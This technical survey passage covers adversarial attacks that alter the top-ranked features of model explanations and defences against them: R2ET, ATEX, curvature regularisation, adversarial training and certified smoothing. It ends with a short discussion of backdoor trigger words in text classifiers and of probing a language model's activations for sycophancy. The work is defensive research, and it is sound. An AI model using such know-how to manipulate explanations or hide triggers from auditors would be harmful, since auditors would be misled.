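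An auditor might use a model's internal activations to test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor is concerned that a model changes its answers when users say they are liberal or conservative. The auditor can look for examples by asking the model questions, but finding none doesn't prove that the model never does it. An auditor with access to the activations can also train a classifier to detect the user's stated politics from them. If no classifier can do so, this is stronger evidence that the model won't adapt its answers to those politics.

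A list of the model's most active concepts can't provide the same evidence. If "conservative" is missing from the top 20, it may be in 21st place and still influence the answer. The classifier test looks for the information anywhere in the activations, so it doesn't depend on a cutoff. A change to the input can also push a concept off the list, as Li and colleagues found in a study of sparse autoencoders when they changed single tokens in the text. However, a classifier may be too simple to find information that is present.

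Casper and colleagues describe methods for interpreting a model's internal workings as imperfect and still under development, and recommend using them alongside other evidence. An auditor can search for inputs that make the model fail, fine-tune it to see whether harmful abilities reappear, and examine its training data and the developer's own test results. Fine-tuning is particularly useful when an explanation shows no sign of a dangerous ability, because a small amount of extra training may reveal the ability without the auditor relying on a list of top concepts. Casper and colleagues' paper predates the audits of 2025 and 2026, so it doesn't show how auditors now use interpretability.

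## Can training keep the top features in place?

Training can make the top features harder to displace. In one experiment, about 36 of the top 50 features stayed in the top 50 after an attack, up from about 23 without this training. But no method has worked best on every dataset, and training that protects one explainer's list can make another explainer's list less stable. All of these defences change the model, so a lender or developer can use them but an outside auditor can't.

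### Penalising changes in the explanation

Training normally adjusts a model's weights to reduce its prediction loss. The most direct defence adds a term for how much the explanation changes near each training input. In a form slightly simplified from the one that Tang and colleagues give, training then minimises

$$\sum_{x} \Big[ L(f(x), y) + \lambda \sum_{x' \text{ near } x} d\big(I(x'), I(x)\big) \Big]$$

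Here $L$ is the prediction loss, $y$ is the correct label, $d$ measures the change in the attribution, and $\lambda$ is the weight on that change.

According to Kamath and colleagues, the first defence against Ghorbani and colleagues' attack was *Robust Attribution Regularization* (Jiefeng Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019), which adds a training term that keeps integrated gradients steady. When Kamath and colleagues ran the top-k attack on flower photographs, models trained this way kept more of their top pixels than ordinary models did.

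Tang and colleagues see two drawbacks in penalising the change directly. Training has to compute second derivatives for every example. The penalty also treats the explanation of the original input as correct, although it may be noisy.

Their own method, ATEX, only compares predictions. It starts from a trained model $f$ and fine-tunes a copy $g$ to minimise

$$L\big(g(x), f(x)\big) + \alpha \sum_{x^i} \sum_{x^p} L\big(g(x^p), f(x^i)\big)$$

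The points $x^i$ lie on a line through $x$ in the direction of its explanation. Each $x^p$ is one sideways step away from one of them, at right angles to the explanation. The loss trains the copy to keep its prediction unchanged under these sideways steps. If that holds for every sideways step, the gradient has no sideways component, so it must still point along the original explanation. In the lender's three-feature model, the attack step worked out earlier is almost exactly sideways, but it still raises the score slightly, mostly because of curvature. ATEX would train the model to remove most of that rise.

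Tang and colleagues attacked the top 50 pixels with budgets of up to 0.08 on a 0 to 1 scale. At the largest budget, ATEX kept 70% of the top pixels on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 48% for a softplus network without it. On MNIST the figures were 81% and 68%. Accuracy on Fashion-MNIST was 88.4% at the smallest training distance and 87.0% at the largest.

The test favoured the defence, because the sampling distance in training always equalled the attacker's budget, which a real defender would have to guess. On MNIST, ATEX kept more of the top pixels at a budget of 0.08 than at 0.02 (81% against 76%), probably because the training had also covered a larger area.

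### Lowering the curvature

Other defences reduce how fast the gradient turns. Dombrowski and colleagues proposed several in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2021). One adds the size of the Hessian to the loss:

$$L_{cls} + \lambda\,\|H(x)\|$$

where $L_{cls}$ is the classification loss. Weight decay, a standard technique that keeps a network's weights small, limits the Hessian indirectly. Replacing ReLU with softplus smooths out the kinks. In *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020), Zifan Wang and colleagues penalise the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, which measures the curvature in the direction where the gradient changes fastest.

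A flatter model doesn't necessarily have a more stable ranking. Suppose the lender halves every score and the approval threshold. The decisions stay the same, but the curvature and the margins both fall by half. The margin between the first two features is now 0.05 instead of 0.1, and the difference between their Hessian rows is 4 instead of 8. An input change of 0.0125 is still enough to make the two features tie. Training can therefore reduce a curvature penalty without making the list harder to attack.

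### Widening the margins as well

Chen and colleagues designed R2ET to address both parts of the problem. It minimises

$$L_{cls} \;-\; \lambda_1 \sum_{i=1}^{k} \sum_{j=k+1}^{n} h(x, i, j) \;+\; \lambda_2\, \|H(x)\|_2$$

The classification loss keeps the predictions accurate. The middle term widens the margins across the top-k cutoff, and the last term lowers the curvature.

In the lender's model, reducing the coefficient of $x_2$ from 0.9 to 0.8 doubles the margin between the first two features, so the attacker needs twice as large a change to swap them. Halving the coefficient of the product term from 4 to 2 also doubles the necessary change. Doing both raises it from 0.0125 to 0.05. The classification loss limits how far training can reduce these coefficients, since the model still has to fit the data.

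In each round of training, R2ET protects the model's feature ranking from the previous round. When it starts from an already trained model, it protects that model's ranking. This means nobody has to specify which features should be on the list.

R2ET is designed to add little computation to training. It aims to increase thickness, the average margin along the paths from the clean input to altered inputs, but computing that average directly would take two backward passes through the network for every point on every path. With ten altered inputs and ten points per path, that is 200 passes per training example. Chen and colleagues therefore derive a lower bound on the average that depends only on the margin and curvature at the clean input. They estimate the curvature by comparing the gradient there with the gradient at one nearby point. The margins come from the same gradient scores, so R2ET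 needs only two extra backward passes. Adversarial training requires a search for a damaging input each time an example is used, and the versions that Chen and colleagues cite take 40 steps per search.

A more obvious choice would be to maximise the margin divided by the curvature, as in their bound on safe input changes. An earlier version of the paper, *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2022), reports that training on this ratio was unstable and hardly converged.

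### Which defence keeps the most features?

The table shows top-k overlap under ERAttack for gradient explanations, with the undefended models' results repeated for comparison. "Margins only" is R2ET without the curvature term, and "curvature only" is R2ET without the margin term.

| Training | Adult | Bank | COMPAS | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ADHD | BP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 87.6% | 83.0% | 84.2% | 59.0% | 66.5% | 45.5% | 69.4% |
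| Weight decay | 91.7% | 82.4% | 87.7% | 59.1% | 64.2% | 47.6% | 69.4% |
| Softplus | 97.4% | 95.4% | 99.5% | 62.9% | 67.2% | 42.5% | 68.7% |
| Curvature only | 87.1% | 78.4% | 82.6% | 85.2% | 77.1% | 58.2% | 75.0% |
| Margins only | 97.5% | 100.0% | 91.0% | 82.8% | 67.3% | 60.7% | 70.9% |
| R2ET | 92.1% | 80.4% | 92.0% | 85.7% | 75.0% | 71.6% | 71.5% |

The best evidence for combining the margin and curvature terms comes from the ADHD brain networks, where each term helps and the two together keep far more features than either does alone. On MNIST, R2ET raises overlap from 59.0% to 85.7%, but lowering the curvature alone reaches 85.2%, so the margin term adds only 0.5 percentage points.

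On Bank, R2ET does slightly worse than no defence, although training with only its margin term keeps the whole top-k list. The curvature term causes the drop, perhaps by shrinking the margins along with the curvature, as in the example of the halved scores. On COMPAS, softplus beats R2ET by more than seven points without any extra term in the loss.

Chen and colleagues recommend the margins-only version for data with few features and the full version for data with many. They suggest that the top features are easier to separate from the rest when there are few features overall. The advice fits Adult and Bank, but on COMPAS the full version is slightly better. They also derived the advice from these same results, so it needs testing on new datasets.

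Chen and colleagues also tried two variants that train on only the k pairs of features closest to the cutoff. One has the best result on CIFAR-10, 78.0%, but scores only 75.1% on Bank. R2ET and its variants are best on most datasets, as the paper concludes, but this compares the best of four versions with each rival, and a developer has to choose one version. For a new dataset, it is safest to train several models, attack each one on held-out examples and keep the one with the most stable list.

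A developer may not have to train a model from scratch. When Chen and colleagues retrained undefended models for at most ten rounds, the margins-only version reached 100% on Adult and Bank and 97.8% on COMPAS.

The best defence can also change with the length of the list. On COMPAS, R2ET kept 79.4% of the top two features and the undefended model kept 66.1%, while weight decay and softplus both kept 100%. On that dataset, a lender that gives applicants two reasons would do better with either of these simpler methods.

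### Changing the learning rate instead

Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, lower the curvature without adding a term to the loss. They raise the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move in each training step, until training is nearly unstable. Large steps tend to move the model away from weights where a small adjustment would change the loss sharply. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, this also lowers the expected curvature with respect to the input.

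They compared several defences on Imagenette, a small set of photographs in ten classes. Their measure scales both attributions to length 1, takes the distance between them and subtracts a penalty if the prediction changes. A value of 0 means the attack had no effect, and 2 is the maximum.

| Training | ResNet-50: sensitivity | ResNet-50: accuracy | ViT-B/16: sensitivity | ViT-B/16: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
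| Ordinary | 0.61 | 77% | 0.11 | 67% |
| Smoother units from the start | 0.10 | 75% | 0.07 | 63% |
| Smoother units added after training | 0.00 | 10% | 0.06 | 59% |
| Gradient penalty | 0.11 | 84% | 0.08 | 74% |
| Adversarial training | 0.21 | 78% | 0.08 | 68% |
| Large learning rate | 0.10 | 83% | 0.07 | 73% |

The large learning rate did about as well as the gradient penalty, which made training roughly four times slower. Mehrpanah and colleagues call that penalty explicit curvature regularisation, but their formula penalises the size of the gradient, not how fast the gradient changes. Stability alone is not enough to judge a defence. The ResNet-50 with a sensitivity of 0.00 had explanations that never moved, but its accuracy was no better than guessing among ten classes.

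These results don't show how many top features stay on the list. A sensitivity of 0.10 corresponds to a turn of about 6 degrees if the prediction stays the same, and in the lender's model a turn of less than 5 degrees changed the top feature. Mehrpanah and colleagues also trained every model from scratch on small datasets, and they leave larger datasets and pretrained transformers to future work.

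### Does the protection carry over to another explainer?

Chen and colleagues trained R2ET with gradient explanations and then attacked the same models' SmoothGrad and integrated-gradients explanations. They say that R2ET and its variants consistently keep the most top features regardless of the explainer. Their own figures contradict this:

| Dataset | SmoothGrad, undefended | SmoothGrad, R2ET | Integrated gradients, undefended | Integrated gradients, R2ET |
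|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 94.0% | 99.3% | 71.8% | 54.0% |
| Bank | 90.0% | 88.9% | 88.1% | 84.4% |
| COMPAS | 92.9% | 99.7% | 94.7% | 100.0% |
| MNIST | 67.9% | 88.5% | 82.8% | 90.4% |
| ADHD | 39.0% | 67.2% | 56.9% | 65.8% |
| BP | 59.6% | 64.0% | 60.8% | 65.0% |

With integrated gradients on Adult, R2ET does worse than no defence, losing almost 18 points. The other defences in the same comparison also do worse, and the best of them, softplus, reaches only 63.9%. R2ET still helps in most other cases, and with SmoothGrad on the ADHD networks the gain is even larger than with the original explainer.

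Part of the difficulty may be that integrated gradients depends on gradients along the whole path from the baseline to the input, while R2ET stabilizes them only around real inputs. Features that equal their baseline also all score zero, and training can't break those ties. Neither point fully explains why the list became less stable. A lender that trains a model for stable gradients and then takes its reasons from integrated gradients would have to test that combination separately.

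Attention-based explanations are harder to protect. A transformer divides its attention among the patches of an image, and some explainers use these shares as the attribution. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that defences for gradient explanations often fail to help attention explanations and can make them worse.

The shares of attention across patches have to add up to one. An attacker can shift little of the attention if it is spread almost evenly and can't become much more concentrated, but nearly all of it if attention can settle on one or two patches. A large learning rate makes concentrated attention possible, so the training that steadied the gradient made the attention less stable. Mehrpanah and colleagues restored the benefit by removing the rule that the shares add up to one. This worked only with some activation functions, and developers can't reuse the weights of existing transformers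 with it.

### Does ordinary adversarial training help?

Ordinary adversarial training teaches a model the correct labels for inputs that an attacker has changed to cause wrong ones. This protects predictions, but it might also make explanations more stable by making the model less sensitive to small input changes. *Explainability-Guided Defense*, a 2026 paper that uses LIME to find unstable features and suppress them during training, argues that robust models tend to have more stable explanations. However, the paper aims to protect predictions and does not test top-k attacks.

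Studies disagree about whether adversarial training helps keep the top features in place. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) reports no benefit. Kamath and colleagues found that adversarially trained models kept more of their top pixels under the top-k attack on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, traffic signs and flower photographs. They report that the advantage disappears on larger datasets.

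Their evidence for the last claim comes from ImageNet, but there they added random noise instead of running the top-k attack. The effect also depended on the explainer:

| Explainer | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 38% | 17% |
| Integrated gradients | 26% | 19% |
| DeepLIFT | 29% | 56% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 10% | 24% |

The figures are the share of the top 1,000 pixels that stayed in place. Two other explainers also lost pixels, so four of the six did worse after adversarial training and two did much better. These mixed results don't support a general conclusion about large datasets, and they don't show how adversarially trained ImageNet models would fare against an attacker. In Mehrpanah and colleagues' experiment, which did use a deliberate search, adversarial training reduced ResNet-50's sensitivity from 0.61 to 0.21. This is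 evidence that adversarial training helps on photographs, though the experiment used Imagenette, which is much smaller than ImageNet.

Chen and colleagues tested a different version, which trains on inputs that the ranking attack has changed. It lowered overlap on Adult from 87.6% to 68.4% but raised it on the ADHD networks from 45.5% to 59.4%. According to their formula, training measured only the prediction error on the changed inputs. The attack tries to keep predictions unchanged, so that error is a poor measure of whether the explanation has changed. A stronger comparison method would also penalise the margins lost at each changed input. Chen and colleagues chose a fast method to keep training times similar and left out slower ones designed for explanations, so their poor results for adversarial training are little evidence of how well those slower methods work.

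Adversarial training seems to help keep the top features in place on small image datasets. For large photographs and tabular data, the published tests are too indirect to settle the dispute over whether it helps.

### What if the attacker knows about the defence?

Chen and colleagues give their attacker the defended model's weights and architecture, and the attacker differentiates that model's explanations directly. This avoids overstating the defence's strength, which can happen when the attack is computed on a different model.

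A defence can also make the derivatives useless for finding damaging inputs without removing those inputs, a problem known as obfuscated gradients. In the 2022 version of their paper, Chen and colleagues say they saw no sign of this.

They did not, however, design ERAttack to exploit R2ET's weaknesses. R2ET increases the sum of all the margins across the cutoff, and ERAttack reduces the same sum. In the six-feature loan application, raising the score for savings from 1.2 to 2.2 would increase the sum from 6.0 to 9.0, but education would still be only 0.3 ahead of spouse. Training can thus lower the loss by strengthening a feature that was already safe. ERAttack may then needlessly target that feature too, while an attacker who knew how R2ET worked could concentrate on the narrowest margin. The variants that train on the closest pairs should be less vulnerable to such an attack.

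The search in Mehrpanah and colleagues' comparison may have been weak for another reason. They attacked ReLU networks without replacing the ReLU units with softplus, because they explain the logarithm of the predicted probability, which has second derivatives even in a ReLU network. But those derivatives come from the step that turns class scores into probabilities. They contain no information about where the network's kinks are, and they almost vanish when the predicted probability is close to 1. The search could therefore have missed damaging changes, which would explain some of the low sensitivities. The networks with smoother units don't have this problem, so the comparison may be slightly biased against them.

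### The cost in accuracy and faithfulness

R2ET gained the most stability on the ADHD networks, but the model became less accurate, with AUC falling from 0.766 to 0.717. Chen and colleagues write that they included only ADHD models with an AUC of at least 0.74, but R2ET falls below that in their detailed results. The curvature-only model kept an AUC of 0.762, but its overlap was 58.2%, compared with 71.6% for R2ET. A hospital choosing between the two would have to weigh 13 more points of overlap against the extra diagnostic errors.

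Elsewhere, R2ET had little effect on AUC. On the BP networks, its AUC was 0.683, compared with 0.681 for the undefended model. On MNIST, the R2ET versions with the best trade-offs lost less than two points of AUC and gained 20 to 40 points of overlap.

A stable list is useful only if the model depends on the features in it. Chen and colleagues tested this by removing top features and measuring how much the prediction changed. The average change was larger for R2ET than for the undefended model on all six datasets, rising from 0.14 to 0.24 on Bank and from 0.16 to 0.26 on MNIST. They also counted how many top features they had to remove before the label changed. The share removed was smaller with R2ET on Bank, MNIST and the ADHD networks, but larger on Adult, COMPAS and the BP networks. Keeping only the top features gave nearly the same results with and without R2ET.

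There is no sign here that R2ET gains stability by listing irrelevant features. Part of the larger change in predictions could come from the model being more sensitive to the removal of any feature. Removing random features for comparison would test this. Chen and colleagues' version of adversarial training did much worse on COMPAS. It kept 84.2% of the top features under attack, the same share as the undefended model, but removing the top features changed its predictions by only 0.10 on average, compared with 0.37 for the undefended model.

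## Can an explanation be guaranteed to keep its top features?

An explanation can be guaranteed to keep its top features, but so far only for very small changes to the input, and usually only if the explanation is modified. The guarantee is called a certificate. It is a proof that top-k overlap won't fall below a given level, or that certain items will stay in the top k, for every input change within a stated radius. Tests of a defence are weaker evidence because a better attack might still succeed. The main way to obtain a certificate is randomised smoothing, which averages an explanation over many noisy copies of the input.

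### Defences without a proof

Some defences change how an explainer computes its scores but offer no guarantee. The simplest averages the scores over noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does, but this helped on only some of the datasets described earlier. An attacker who knows about the averaging can also differentiate the averaged scores to craft the attack.

Manifold Integrated Gradients changes the path along which integrated gradients adds up gradients. The usual path is a straight line, and the images along it don't resemble the training data. Zaher and colleagues argue that gradients at such images are irregular and that attacks exploit this. They train a variational autoencoder, in which one network compresses an image into a short list of numbers and a second network reconstructs the image from that list. Their method then follows the shortest path through images that the second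 network can produce.

They altered photographs so that the map from ordinary integrated gradients would resemble the map of a different image. The table shows how similar each method's map was before and after the attack, on a scale where 1 means identical.

| Photographs and classifier | Integrated gradients | Averaged over noise | Manifold version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, VGG-16 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
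| Pets, ResNet-18 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Pets, InceptionV1 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Flowers, VGG-16 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Flowers, ResNet-18 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Flowers, InceptionV1 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.71 |

The manifold version did best in every row, but the attack was designed for the straight path. Zaher and colleagues acknowledge that new attacks could target their method. They also trained the classifiers on the autoencoder's reconstructions, so these results don't show how well the method works with an existing model. They don't report top-k overlap.

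Another option is to look for altered inputs and refuse to explain them. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) mention anomaly detection as one way to do this, citing a 2023 paper by Carmichael and Scheirer. This could work for images with unnatural noise, but it would not help with the refused loan described earlier, where the altered record looked genuine.

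### How averaging limits an attacker

Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, use averaging to prove a limit on how much an attacker can change an explanation. They add normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every input value, compute an attribution with scores between 0 and 1 for each noisy copy, and average the scores. If an attacker moves the input by a distance $\rho$, the distribution of noisy copies moves by the same distance. When $\rho$ is small compared with $\sigma$, the old and new distributions mostly overlap, so the average can't change much.

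The exact limit uses $\Phi(z)$, the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The inverse, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, is the $z$ for which that probability is $p$, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5) = 0$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.8) \approx 0.84$. If $h$ is a feature's averaged score, an input change of length $\rho$ can move $\Phi^{-1}(h)$ by at most $\rho/\sigma$. This holds for any model and any explainer with scores between 0 and 1.

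In the worst case, a feature inside the top k falls by $\rho/\sigma$ on this scale while a feature outside rises by the same amount. Levine and colleagues therefore certify that at least $i$ of the top $k$ features stay in the top $k$ if

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(h_{[i]}) - \frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\right) \ge h_{[2k-i]}$$

Here $h_{[i]}$ is the $i$-th highest averaged score at the current input, and $\rho$ is the L2 length of the largest change the certificate covers.

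Suppose that $k = 10$ and $\rho/\sigma = 0.1$, and that the 8th, 9th, 11th and 12th scores are 0.80, 0.72, 0.66 and 0.60.

| Features to certify ($i$) | $i$-th score | After subtracting 0.2 on the normal scale | Score to beat | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.66 (11th) | Fails |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.60 (12th) | Holds |

The certificate guarantees that at least eight of the top ten features stay in the top ten, a top-k overlap of at least 80%, for every change of length up to $0.1\sigma$. The other two may also stay, but the condition isn't enough to prove it.

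Levine and colleagues' proof supports a slightly stronger result. If fewer than nine features stay in the top ten, at least two others must enter, and one of them must have started in 12th place or lower. At least one of the first nine must also drop out, so the feature from 12th place or lower must overtake it. It is therefore enough to compare the 9th score with the 12th instead of the 11th. Since 0.65 is more than 0.60, nine features stay. The published condition is always one place too strict. It can never certify the whole list, because for $i = k$ it compares the k-th score with itself.

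In the lender's three-feature model, smoothing certifies the top feature but doesn't make it any harder to displace. At the input (1, 1, 0), the gradient ranks $x_1$ first as long as $x_3$ stays below 0.0125. If the explainer adds noise with $\sigma = 0.02$ and records which feature comes first in each noisy copy, $x_1$ leads in about 73% of the copies and $x_2$ in 27%. With these shares, the formula certifies $x_1$ for changes up to 0.0125. This is exactly the safe radius calculated earlier from the margin and the curvature, but finding it this way doesn't require the Hessian.

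### Why 50 noisy copies are too few

The proof concerns the average over infinitely many noisy copies, which an explainer can only estimate. With $q$ copies and $n$ input values, every estimated score is within

$$c = \sqrt{\frac{\ln\big(2n/(1-p)\big)}{2q}}$$

of its true average with probability at least $p$. To be safe, Levine and colleagues subtract $c$ from the $i$-th score and leave the same allowance for its rival.

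About 50 copies are enough for a steady SmoothGrad map but too few for a certificate. For a photograph with 150,528 values and $p = 0.95$, 50 copies give $c = 0.395$. The explainer could then certify the order of two scores only if they differed by at least 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, even without an attack. In the worked case, the lower limit for the score of 0.80 would fall below zero.

Levine and colleagues use 8,192 copies, which reduces $c$ to 0.031. The eight features in the worked case then remain certified, with 0.67 against 0.60. Smaller inputs help little because $n$ appears inside a logarithm. For a table with 28 features, 50 copies would still require two scores to differ by about 0.53.

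### Why the scores become ones and zeros

Averaging ordinary gradient scores guaranteed almost none of the top features, even with 8,192 copies. When Levine and colleagues averaged squared gradients for ImageNet photographs, the best certificate covered only 0.023% of the top-k set, or about seven out of 30,000 values. The set contained a fifth of all input values.

The likely cause is that they scale the scores to between 0 and 1 by dividing each map by its largest score. If one pixel's gradient is 100 times the typical size, most other scores end up near 0.01 and differ only slightly. Setting the highest 1% of scores to 1 was enough to produce useful certificates, which supports this explanation.

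Their main method, Sparsified SmoothGrad, removes the differences in size altogether. In each noisy copy, it gives a score of 1 to the values with the largest gradients, which make up a fixed fraction of all the values, and 0 to the rest. An averaged score of 0.80 means that the value was in that top fraction in 80% of the copies.

This version also has a guarantee for individual features. If each copy marks $k/2$ features with a 1, the averaged scores add up to $k/2$, so at most $k$ features can score one half or more. A feature marked in at least half of the copies therefore stays in the top $k$ if the attacker's change is tiny compared with the noise and the explainer uses enough copies. With $\rho/\sigma = 0.1$, the feature is only guaranteed to stay in the top $1.2k$.

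An explanation with an empty certificate may still withstand attack. Levine and colleagues also attacked explanations of CIFAR-10 images, including those from a version of their method that gradients can pass through. This version kept more top features than SmoothGrad, but about as many as the average of squared gradients, whose ImageNet certificates were nearly empty.

### Other norms and other maps

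Levine and colleagues' certificate covers input changes of limited L2 length, while the original top-k attack limits the change to each pixel separately. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) extends the guarantee to other norms, including this per-feature limit. It uses a different noise distribution for each norm and replaces the ones and zeros with a fixed list of values, one for each rank. It bounds the effect of an input change using Rényi divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are.

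Liu and colleagues say their bound is significantly tighter than the earlier one. They report about 10% better robustness in experiments, and twice the robustness when they can use only a few noisy copies.

*Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping* (Gu, Weng and colleagues, 2023) introduces CORGI, which certifies class activation maps without adding noise. These maps add up the outputs of a network's last convolutional layer, weighting each by its contribution to the predicted class. For a given per-pixel budget, CORGI calculates the lowest and highest value each position in the map could take. If the lowest possible value inside the top-k set is at least as high as the highest possible value outside it, every position in the set must stay there. CORGI then uses binary search to look for the largest budget that passes this test.

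For one "no entry" sign, CORGI certified all of the top 15 positions up to a budget of 0.0009. An attack with a budget of 0.002 displaced one of them, and an attack with a budget of 0.07 displaced 12. Across two kinds of traffic sign, the smallest successful attack typically had about five times the certified budget, excluding nine of the 200 images, which had much larger gaps. The true limit lies between these two budgets, so on a typical image CORGI's certificate is at most about five times too small.

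CORGI has been practical only for small networks. The tests used 48-by-48-pixel images and a network with four convolutional layers, and each image still took about a minute. The certificate doesn't guarantee the predicted label, but Gu and colleagues note that one can combine it with a separate certificate for the label.

They also found that the certified budget was larger when the scores at ranks k and k+1 were further apart, so they suggest choosing k where the gap is wide. In the six-feature loan application, a list of three reasons would be harder to change than a list of two, because the gap after the third feature is wider.

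### Certifying individual pixels

A certified overlap of 80% doesn't show which features are safe. Anani and colleagues give a result for every pixel instead. They run an explainer on noisy copies of an image and mark the highest-scoring pixels in each copy, for example the top half. Each pixel then has one of three outcomes:

- certified important, if more than a share $\tau$ of the copies mark it;
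- certified unimportant, if more than a share $\tau$ leave it unmarked;
- no guarantee, if neither is true.

The explainer estimates these shares from a limited number of copies, so it applies a statistical test before certifying a pixel. The certified radius is

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

With $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\tau = 0.75$, this gives $R = 0.10$. The formula follows from the same limit as before. A change of length $R$ can lower a share of 0.75 no further than one half, so most noisy copies still agree about the pixel.

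Anani and colleagues state that a certified pixel keeps its outcome for every input within the radius, but the argument proves only that the majority result among the copies stays the same. An attack within the radius can still remove the certificate. If 80% of the copies mark a pixel as important, an attack of length 0.10 could reduce that share to about 57%. Most copies would still mark the pixel, but the test would not certify it on the altered image.

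The researchers tested 12 explainers on five ImageNet classifiers: ResNet-18, Wide ResNet-50-2, ResNet-152, VGG-11 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Two of the explainers, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and class activation mapping, were not adapted to the transformer. The researchers used 100 photographs that ResNet-18 and VGG-11 had classified with high confidence, with 100 noisy copies of each.

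For maps computed at the level of input pixels, RISE had the highest share of certified pixels, followed by LRP. RISE is a query-only explainer that hides random parts of an image and records how the prediction changes. The plain gradient, guided backpropagation (a variant that keeps only positive gradients), integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input had almost no certified pixels. These four methods are closely related to the explainers in the original top-k attacks.

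Part of RISE's advantage probably comes from its coarse masks, which start as a six-by-six grid. Neighbouring pixels therefore receive similar scores, and noise affects those scores less. However, RISE uses 6,000 masks per explanation, so explaining 100 noisy copies of one photograph requires 600,000 runs of the classifier.

LRP's good result is surprising because the method kept few of its top 1,000 pixels under random noise in Kamath and colleagues' experiment. The two results may still be compatible, because LRP has several versions with different rules, the classifiers differed, and a top half contains about 25,000 pixels rather than 1,000. Users can't assume that LRP's top 1,000 pixels will be stable.

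The share of certified pixels can also mislead when the marked set is small. An explainer that ranked pixels at random in every copy and marked the top 5% would leave each pixel unmarked in 95% of the copies, so with enough copies nearly every pixel would be certified unimportant. If it marked the top half instead, almost no pixels would be certified. The number of pixels certified as important is more informative for anyone interested in the top-ranked pixels.

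Anani and colleagues therefore also tested whether the certified pixels were in the right place. They arranged four photographs of different classes in a grid, asked for an explanation of one class, and measured how many of the pixels certified as important lay in the correct photograph. When they marked the top 10% of pixels as important, almost all the certified ones lay in the correct photograph for LRP, RISE and occlusion (which slides a patch across the image). When they deleted the certified pixels from ordinary photographs, the classifier's confidence fell fastest for LRP and RISE.

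All the explainers had more certified pixels when Anani and colleagues computed the maps at the network's last spatial layer and enlarged them to image size. At that layer, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation had some of the highest shares of certified pixels on the older, non-transformer networks. But their maps were stable because they hardly depended on the image. They showed almost the same grid pattern for every image and located the correct photograph no better than chance.

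### A guarantee for a different attack

*EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) protects against an attacker who changes the label and tries to hide the features responsible, which is the reverse of a top-k attack.

The method works only for models that predict a label from each of many random subsets of the features and take a majority vote. For a text, each prediction uses some of the words and masks the others. A word's score is proportional to the share of subsets containing it for which the model predicted the winning label. The model has already made these predictions, so computing the scores adds only about 0.03 seconds.

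Wang and Jia prove that if an attacker changes at most $T$ words and the label flips, at least $r$ of the changed words appear in the list of highest-scoring words. They calculate $r$ from the votes on the original text and the length of the list. Changing a word affects only the votes from subsets that contain it. In a ten-word text with subsets of two, for example, each word appears in nine of the 45 subsets, so changing it can't affect the other 36 votes. To flip the label, the attacker has to win votes from subsets that include changed words, which raises those words' scores.

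Wang and Jia evaluated this guarantee on film reviews, news articles and short film-review sentences, using 10,000 subsets per text. The guaranteed share of changed words rose when the list was longer and fell when the attacker could change more words. On the IMDb film reviews, they also ran an actual attack that made the model respond to hidden trigger words. The top five words included 89% of the triggers on average, compared with 49% for Shapley values on the underlying model.

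This would help someone investigating a wrong prediction, such as a harmful message that a filter accepted. It offers no protection against a top-k attack, because the guarantee applies only when the label changes.

### How small are the certified changes?

The certified radii are far smaller than the attack budgets. The table compares them on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Levine and colleagues state that they use this scale for ImageNet, and we assume that Anani and colleagues and Gu and colleagues use it too. The attack in the first row changes all 150,528 values of a photograph by the full budget of 8/255, so its L2 length is $8/255 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 12$.

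| Change to the image | Limit | L2 length | Change per value if spread evenly, in levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k attack on a photograph | 8/255 per value | 12 | 8 |
| Certificate, Anani and colleagues | 0.10 in total | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Certificate, Levine and colleagues | 0.03 in total | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| CORGI, one traffic sign | 0.0009 per value | 0.07 | 0.23 |

The attack is about 120 times as long as the radius in Anani and colleagues' main test and 400 times as long as the radius in Levine and colleagues'. If Anani and colleagues added noise after dividing pixel values by their standard deviation, as many ImageNet classifiers require, the first ratio would be several times larger.

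Image files usually store colours in whole levels from 0 to 255. On that scale, a radius of 0.10 lets an attacker change about 650 of the 150,528 values by one level each, and a radius of 0.03 lets them change 58. CORGI's budget for the traffic sign is less than a quarter of one level, so no other image stored this way falls within it. That certificate is useful only if an attacker can send the network unrounded values.

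More noise would give a larger radius, but not enough to cover the attack. With $\tau = 0.75$, a radius of 12 would need noise with a standard deviation of 18 on pixels that range from 0 to 1, which would completely hide the photograph. Anani and colleagues found that most explainers already had fewer certified pixels at a radius of 0.22 than at 0.10.

Certificates may be more practical for tables, which usually have fewer features than images, because the L2 length of a per-feature change grows with the square root of the number of features. Moving each of 28 features by 0.01 gives a length of about 0.05, which smoothing could cover using noise with a standard deviation of 0.08. However, the certificates described here for keeping the top features were tested on images. Yes-or-no fields would also need different treatment, since adding Gaussian noise to them produces records that can't exist.

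### What a certificate leaves open

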